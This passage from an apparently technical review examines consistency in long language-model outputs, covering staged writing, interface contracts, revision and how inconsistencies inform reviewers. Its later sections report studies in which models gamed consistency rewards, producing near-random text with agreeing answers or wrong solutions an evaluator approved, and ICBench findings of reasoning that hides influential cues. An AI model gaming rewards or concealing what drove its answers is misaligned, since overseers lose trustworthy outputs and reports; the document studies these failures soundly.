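| 3,000 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

ConWriter scored best at every length, but the scores are based on few errors. At 12,000 words, they correspond to about 26 errors in 60 directly generated stories and about 15 in 60 ConWriter stories. With two of the three models, ConWriter's stories were also about a third longer, which can lower the measured error density because judges report fewer errors per word in longer texts. The fairest comparison uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose stories were nearly the same length with both methods. Its error density was 0.66 with direct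 generation and 0.33 with ConWriter, or about 16 and 8 errors per 20 stories.

In a measurement on five prompts, "direct generation" took an average of 10 to 27 calls per story, depending on the model, so it was not strictly a single pass either. ConWriter took 33 to 80 calls and used 3 to 13 times as many tokens.

Error density did not always rise with the target length. For direct generation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell from 1.07 at 3,000 words to 0.66 at 12,000. The paper warns that this doesn't mean longer stories are easier to write, citing the small sample and differences between models. The judge also tends to miss errors in long texts, which may explain part of the drop. ConWriter's error density roughly tripled over the same range, and its advantage over direct generation shrank from 86% to 51%.

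Removing the uncertainty monitor raised ConWriter's error density with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0.13 to 0.55 at the shortest length. The lower figure reflects a single error in 20 stories, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a model's uncertainty can help decide where to check more closely, even if it detects errors poorly by itself.

Repeated correction can also fail or introduce new problems. With GPT-5, ConWriter lowered the density from 0.31 to 0.07 at 3,000 words but was unreliable at the longer lengths. After many repair requests, the model sometimes left the errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required length.

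### Single-pass and staged writing with the same model

In the comparison described earlier, DOME did worse than a single call with the same model. Wan and Chen tested three other staged methods on 10,000-word stories. The table gives the contradictions their judge reported per 10,000 words and the cost of generating one story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Cost per story |
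|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 9.3 | 8.0 | $0.02 |
| StoryWriter (several agents, compressed history) | 11.8 | 7.7 | $0.07 |
| DOME (database of facts) | 16.8 | 11.4 | $0.76 |
| Running summary | 9.2 | 6.7 | $0.19 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | $0.17 |

Only some versions of staged writing help. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent had 31% fewer reports than a single call but cost about eight times as much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it had 14% fewer reports than a single call. DOME was the most expensive because it made about 3,500 calls per story.

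Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with single calls to the same model, but the budgets were not equal. For the price of one NSTAgent story, a writer could generate eight stories in single calls and keep the one with the fewest reported contradictions, though judging them would cost extra. Wan and Chen did not test this. Choosing the best of eight might well eliminate NSTAgent's advantage at 10,000 words, but generating 100,000 words in a single call is not yet realistic.

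### Storing the request in the first token

SinkTrack, by Liu and colleagues, tackles fading attention inside the model by using the attention sink at the first token. This token normally can't contain information about the user's request, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Before the model starts to write, SinkTrack lets the first token attend to the request in every fifth layer and take in information from it. All other tokens work as usual. A cruder version that overwrote the first token's stored values made the model produce nonsense.

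On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 78.7% when simply asked the question to 79.8%. The main result for text, a gain of 21.6 percentage points on the same test, is relative to step-by-step reasoning, which did badly there. On QuAC, a test with follow-up questions, the gain over simply asking fell from 5.3 points in the shortest dialogues to 1.1 in the full set. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single token may not hold enough information for long contexts. Gains on questions about images were often much larger.

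SinkTrack adds less than a millisecond to the 36 milliseconds that Llama-3.1-8B needed to read a prompt. However, these tests measured answers to questions, not consistency in long outputs. Because SinkTrack stores the request before the model starts writing, it could preserve a user's instruction to write `user_id`, but not a spelling that the model chooses in the first file. The same limit applies to Xiang's boost to the prompt's attention scores.

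### Agreeing on names before writing

Two files can also be inconsistent because their shared names weren't chosen in advance. CodeTeam, a system that writes whole programs (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), therefore defines the interfaces first. Four copies of a model each draft a design that lists every file, its purpose, the signatures of its public functions and the files it depends on. Software discards designs that refer to undeclared files or contain circular dependencies, and another copy of the model picks the best of the rest.

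The system writes each file only after finishing the files it depends on. If several are ready, it starts with the one that has the longest chain of unwritten files depending on it. The model sees short interface briefs of other files, with their signatures and recent changes, instead of their full code. It then writes temporary tests, runs them and fixes the faults they reveal, for up to three rounds.

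For the nine-file application, the brief for the last file might look like this:

```
file: static/profile.js
depends on: server/users.py
receives: {"user_id": integer, "minutes": integer}
```

The model would write the ninth file with this brief in its prompt instead of the other eight files. It would still tend to write `userId` in JavaScript, but the correct name would be close by, stated as an explicit rule. If it used the wrong name anyway, the field check described earlier could compare the file with the brief, and the system could ask for a correction to that line alone. The brief has to stay up to date, because if someone renamed the field in the first file but not in the brief, the brief would lead the model to use the old name.

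Wang and colleagues tested CodeTeam on 104 Python programs, with five attempts at each and the same 27-billion-parameter model for every method. CodeTeam's programs passed 48.2% of the tests on average, compared with 33.3% for a single pass, but none passed every test. CodeTeam used nearly 40 times as much computing time as the single pass. A single agent given about the same computing time passed 45.8%, so most of CodeTeam's lead over a single pass probably came from the extra computation.

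Parts were removed or changed one at a time on 24 of the programs to find out which ones mattered. The table shows each result as a difference from a version that passed 55.0% of the tests.

| Change | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No testing and repair | −7.2 | −10.1 to −4.3 |
| Direct plan in place of the whole design | −5.3 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| Interface briefs never updated | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
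| Ready files written in alphabetical order | −2.5 | −6.3 to +1.3 |

None of these changes isolates the effect of declared signatures. Replacing the design also removes the file list and the division of work, and the outdated briefs still contain the original signatures. The last change also keeps the basic order, in which each file waits for the files it depends on. The results support using an interface contract alongside the other measures, but testing and repair has the clearest effect.

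### Blocking tokens that break a format

A model can sample the wrong name even when the right one is in its context. Constrained decoding prevents this by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero before sampling. If the only permitted field name beginning with `user` is `user_id`, a 3% chance of `Id` after `user` becomes 0%. The same technique can ensure that every date has the same format or that every opening bracket has a closing one. It requires no second pass over the output, but someone has to write the rules.

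The rules cover only the form of the output. They can require an age to be a whole number, but they can't determine whether a character described as "two years older" than someone else should be 34 or 36. They can also hide a mistake. If the model has written `user` and was about to complete it as `userName`, but the rules permit only `user_id`, the output will contain a valid field where the program needs a person's name.

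*MulFCoder* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns pictures of web pages into code for several programming frameworks, and enforces rules after the code is written instead of during sampling. A contract specifies which files the model may change and what form each component must take. Quick checks then test whether the code is well formed, imports what it uses and follows the contract, and the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair any failure. More of the programs compiled, but some repairs simplified complex parts of the page, so the page sometimes looked less like the picture.

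### Revising afterwards

A second pass can remove errors that got through, but it also puts correct text at risk. Suppose that a text has *W* wrong statements and *C* correct ones. If a revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong statements and spoils a share *h* of the correct ones, it reduces the number of errors only if

*r* × *W* > *h* × *C*

If a story has 2 wrong statements and 198 correct ones, a reviser that fixes 55% of the errors lowers the total number of errors only if it makes fewer than 0.6% of the correct statements wrong.

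Some models spoil far more than that when they reconsider short answers. Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. On school mathematics problems, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points while turning 19.1% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so at least 37% of its first answers must have been wrong. Models with better first answers have less to gain. In a question-answering test reported in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a second pass lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%.

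Neither result includes a count of contradictions in a long text before and after revision, so it is uncertain whether a second pass by the same model removes more contradictions than it adds. A complete rewrite looks risky because most statements in a long text are already correct. Repairing only flagged passages puts much less of the text at risk. Most of ConStory-Checker's reports were right in the test with planted errors, so targeted repairs would have touched few consistent passages. Revision is also safer when it draws on outside evidence, such as the test results CodeTeam uses.

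*Reviser* (2026) describes small models that can delete earlier tokens as they write. They make about three deletions for every 100 new tokens. Most of the deleted tokens were very improbable, and the paper describes the effect as local clean-up, not as evidence of better text. Such a model might well leave an inconsistent `userId` in a JavaScript file, because that spelling looks normal there.

Diffusion models can change tokens in any order, but they don't automatically correct themselves. *Sumi* (2026) gave its model up to seven extra passes, but at most 1% of the final tokens changed and accuracy stayed the same. The model reversed most of the changes it made.

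Training a model to revise seems to work better. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026), a diffusion model trained this way gained 6.0 to 10.6 percentage points in accuracy when revision was switched on, without more computation. It made only one or two changes per response on average. In code, it changed function bodies about four times as often as function signatures and descriptions. This is promising for consistency because other parts of a program rely on the signatures, but the gains were in correct answers, not in agreement between distant parts of a long text.

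## What inconsistency tells a reviewer about an output

A reviewer who has time to read only some of a thousand long outputs could use inconsistencies to choose among them, because software can find many inconsistencies easily. An inconsistency may itself be a defect that needs repair. It may also mean that the same output is more likely to have other defects, or reveal something about the model's reliability or aims. The evidence is much stronger for some of these three claims than for others.

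### The inconsistency as a defect

If two statements can't both be true, at least one is false, and a reviewer can know this without knowing the subject. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to test models on tasks where people can't tell whether any single answer is correct. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

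The check doesn't show which one. The same is true of the two names in the hospital story, so a flag shows an editor where to look but not what to change.

The claim is weaker for conventions. A contradiction or broken interface is a defect whenever the checker has identified it correctly, but many differences in style are harmless.

### Whether one error predicts another

Li and colleagues tested whether different kinds of error occur together by correlating the five error categories of ConStory-Bench across the stories of all their models. Factual errors had a correlation of 0.304 with characterization errors, 0.255 with world-building errors and 0.176 with timeline errors. Style errors had almost no correlation with any other category.

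Even the highest of these correlations, 0.304, is modest, with factual errors accounting for about 9% of the variation in characterization errors. Some of that may not reflect one kind of error predicting another. Longer stories have more room for every kind of error, and weaker models make more of every kind, but Li and colleagues pool all the models and mention no adjustment for length. A judge may also report one mistake under several headings, as Wan and Chen's judge did with planted contradictions.

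Other problems could make the figures too low. Suppose that 10% of stories contain a factual error and 1% contain a style error. If every story with a style error also had a factual error, a style error would be a perfectly reliable warning, but the correlation would be only 0.30, because most stories with factual errors would have no style error. If a style error doubled the risk of a factual error, from 10% to 20%, the correlation would be 0.03, which is easy to mistake for no relationship.

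Missed errors lower the measured correlations further. If errors are rare and the checker misses them at random, the measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the checker's recall rates for the two error types. The checker's recall is 0.625 for factual errors and 0.35 for style errors, so the measured correlation between them would be less than half the true one. For factual and characterization errors, the measured 0.304 would correspond to a true value of about 0.49.

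The correlations between error categories varied widely from model to model. They were weak for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 had correlations above 0.5 between factual and characterization errors. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories, even style and factual errors had a correlation of 0.429. But the published error density implies only about seven style errors in its 1,998 stories, so one or two very faulty stories could have produced that value.

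A quick check of tone or perspective therefore finds style errors and little else. Even if a style error doubled the risk of a factual error, a check that flagged 1% of stories would find only 2% of those with factual errors. The value of checking names is still unknown, because Li and colleagues count confused names as factual errors and give no correlations for the subtypes. Their results cover only fiction. In the generated code that Mothukuri and Parizi examined, structural failures did cluster in some outputs, though the difficulty of the tasks may partly explain this.

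### What a weak warning is worth

A weak predictor can still save time. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10% of outputs are seriously defective, and that a check flags 40% of the defective ones and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 outputs, these rates give the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

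Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged output is defective:

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 31%

The flag triples the probability of a defect, although more than two-thirds of flagged outputs are sound. The absence of a flag is much less informative. It lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%, and 60% of the defective outputs are not flagged. The correlation between flags and defects in this example is 0.27, about the same as between factual and world-building errors in ConStory-Bench, so a correlation of that size can help a reviewer choose what to read. A check unrelated to serious defects would flag 10% of defective and sound outputs alike, and a flagged output would be no more likely to be defective than any other.

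The time the check saves depends on the reviewer's goal. A reviewer with time to read 130 outputs will find 13 defective ones on average by picking at random, or 40 by reading the flagged outputs. Finding 40 at random would take about 400 readings. If each reading takes half an hour, the flags save 135 hours, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than about eight minutes of the reviewer's time per output.

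Reading the flagged outputs first saves little work if the reviewer has to find nearly every defective output. To find 95 of the 100 defective outputs, a reviewer would have to read about 950 outputs in random order, or about 930 if they read the flagged ones first. A reviewer who mainly reads flagged outputs should still read a few unflagged ones, because the flags alone can't show how many defects the check misses.

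### Comparing several outputs instead of one

A reviewer can also look for errors without an answer key by sending the same request several times and comparing the results. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) treats inconsistencies among the responses as signs of possible error. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to programs, whose outputs on the same inputs can be compared exactly.

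Let *E* be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong result on a test input, and *I* the probability that two independently generated programs give different results. Two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, and the probability of that is at most *E* + *E*, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*

If a task has only one correct behaviour and pairs of programs disagree 20% of the time, the error rate must be at least 10%. If the request leaves something open, two programs can differ and both be acceptable.

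Valentin and colleagues had 16 models each write ten programs for every task in two sets of short Python problems. When a model made any errors on a task, disagreement among its ten programs revealed this in 69% of cases on the first set and 66% on the second, with no false alarms. When all ten programs agreed, the average error rate was still 19% on the first set and 5% on the second, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

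Sampling more programs per task catches more errors but costs more. With GPT-4o on the larger set of 426 tasks, two programs per task caught 40% of the faulty cases for $1.76, ten caught 72% for $8.81, and fifty caught 81% for $43.95. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 also increased the share caught, from 54% to 81%.

Agreement between samples measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. Consistency within an output measures whether the model kept to what it had already written. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Comparing names across samples would flag the two working programs described earlier, because they use different spellings even though each is consistent. If the model instead writes `userId` in the ninth file every time, contradicting the earlier files, all the programs fail in the same way. Comparing their behaviour would miss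 the mismatch, but a check within any one program would find it.

Comparing samples is also of little use for fiction, because two stories written from the same prompt will normally have different characters and plots.

### The model's reliability

Inconsistency averaged over many tasks can be good evidence of how correct a model's outputs are overall. When Valentin and colleagues ranked their 16 models by the share of tasks without disagreement, the order closely matched a ranking by correctness (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94).

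Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared how often models broke the rules of probability with how accurate their forecasts turned out to be. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and the probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second if the first happens.

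Violations of the multiplication rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.69 to 0.92, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.67 on questions from forecasting websites but −0.36 to −0.13 on questions based on news articles. So a check that is informative on one kind of question can be misleading on another. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small group of forecasters, and they note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Because the correlations compare forecasters rather than individual forecasts, they help a user choose between models but don't show which forecasts are wrong.

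Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used an LLM judge to decide whether a model's reasoning supported its final answer within a single output. On mathematics problems, a Llama model often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it, and training improved its performance on new problems less than it did for Qwen models. When the researchers first trained a Llama model on worked reasoning, its reasoning supported its answers more often, and the later training improved its performance on new problems more.

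This is fairly good evidence that a mismatch within an output can reveal a weakness in the model. But on science questions, nearly all of the models' reasoning supported their answers, and on graph problems, the share that did was similar for a Qwen model and a Llama model. This share clearly separated the models in only one of the three subjects, unless Rahman and colleagues combined it with the variety of the models' reasoning.

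### The model's aims

The claim about aims has the least support. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICBench and uses it to test eight open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One part of the test keeps the question the same but changes the setting, for example from a free user to a paying one. Another adds a misleading cue, such as a user who is "pretty sure" that the answer is C.

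A third part compares the model's reasoning with its final response. The two may give different answers. The reasoning may describe the answer as a guess, while the response presents a confident derivation of it. The model may also never mention the cue that changed its answer.

Models also give different answers to identical prompts, so Yang and colleagues correct for this when they measure the effect of changing the setting or adding a cue. They sample several answers to the ordinary prompt and calculate how often two of them differ. For each question, they subtract this rate from the rate at which answers to the ordinary and altered prompts differ. They count negative results as zero, so chance alone can produce a final score slightly above zero. They then divide the average by its largest possible value. If ordinary answers differ in 20% of pairs and the altered prompt raises this to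 36%, the score is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2.

Larger models were usually more consistent. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the inconsistency score for changes of setting fell from 0.521 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.100 in the largest. A test that compared stated opinions with chosen actions showed no such trend. The scores were 0.377 for the smallest model, 0.408 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.332 for the largest.

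Yang and colleagues found that in the smallest Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the answer in the reasoning differed from the final answer in more than 30% of the outputs they examined. But they examined only outputs that had already changed with the setting or the cue, so the share among all outputs could be much lower.

Yang and colleagues also asked two Qwen3 models to skip their reasoning or keep to a token limit, and both requests made the models less consistent. Under the token limit, reasoning fell from 78% to 33% of the larger model's response, and the model more often failed to mention what had influenced its answer.

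The paper calls several of these behaviours "scheming", but ICBench measures behaviour, not intent. Shorter reasoning has less room to mention a cue, and larger models are more consistent, which suggests that many of the inconsistencies come from limited ability. To infer an aim, a tester would need to show that a model's inconsistencies systematically favour some outcome, and a slip from `user_id` to `userId` doesn't favour any.

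### Outputs that are consistent and wrong

A reviewer who relies on inconsistency to find errors can miss some, because a consistent output can still be wrong. A biography that repeats the same false date of birth contains no contradiction, and neither does a program that uses the wrong unit in every file.

Comparing samples has the same weakness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in 15 further samples. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common as in small models or slightly more common. A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, about as good as guessing or worse. This is because it treats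 agreement as a sign that an answer is right.

A second model can help, since different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect errors from a model's hidden states. Adding the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879 for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. These were short factual answers, but the difference in errors is also a reason to check a long output with a model other than the one that wrote it.

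### Fewer flags from better models

Inconsistencies may also decline faster than other defects. If only 1% of outputs in the Bayes example were defective and the check still flagged 40% of those and 10% of the rest, about 4% of flagged outputs would be defective. A reviewer would have to read about 26 flagged outputs to find a defective one, compared with about 100 outputs picked at random.

Inconsistencies can persist even in very strong systems. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a position should not change the program's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, but in 0.09% of the positions the evaluation changed by more than 0.5. When the program searched eight times as many positions before each evaluation, the number of failures in their tests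 fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

A tester can also search for failures deliberately. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that altered positions to make the evaluations disagree as much as possible, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions. A reviewer of long stories could similarly focus on ages, dates and rules that appear once and matter again much later.

### Training against a check

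If developers reward a model for passing a consistency check, it may learn to pass the check without correcting its faults. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when they trained the model on the true answers. On the hardest set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because all the answers agreed.

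Rahman and colleagues found a similar collapse in a general Qwen model trained on science questions. Only models specialised in mathematics improved with this reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator model that answered questions about each solution. The model in training learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

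These rewards compare separate answers or rely on an overall judgment. *CLARity* (2025) is more relevant to long outputs because it rewards consistency within the reasoning of a single answer. It warns that very small judge models miss inconsistencies, which lets the model in training receive rewards for inconsistent reasoning. Somewhat larger judges detect the inconsistencies but may lack the knowledge to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut.

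A consistency check can lose its value even if the model isn't trained to pass it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules of probability, the forecasts broke those rules less often but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would satisfy several of the rules.

There is also evidence that rewarding agreement can work. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step combines many problems and a problem's own label contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. If the errors in the labels are unrelated, they largely cancel out. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, majority votes pushed training in the same direction as true answers, within the margin of error. Randomly reversing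 30% of the true labels did not change the direction, but reversing the same share according to a common rule did. Training on true answers still gave better final results.

Wilson and colleagues expect such rewards to fail where errors follow a common pattern. Many consistency checks miss errors in this way. A check that compares only field names misses every mismatch of units, so training against it would not reward a model for getting units right. A model rewarded for avoiding contradictions in stories could learn to mention fewer ages, dates and distances, or to write less. Developers could detect these problems by keeping some checks out of training and by tracking how many checkable details each output contains.
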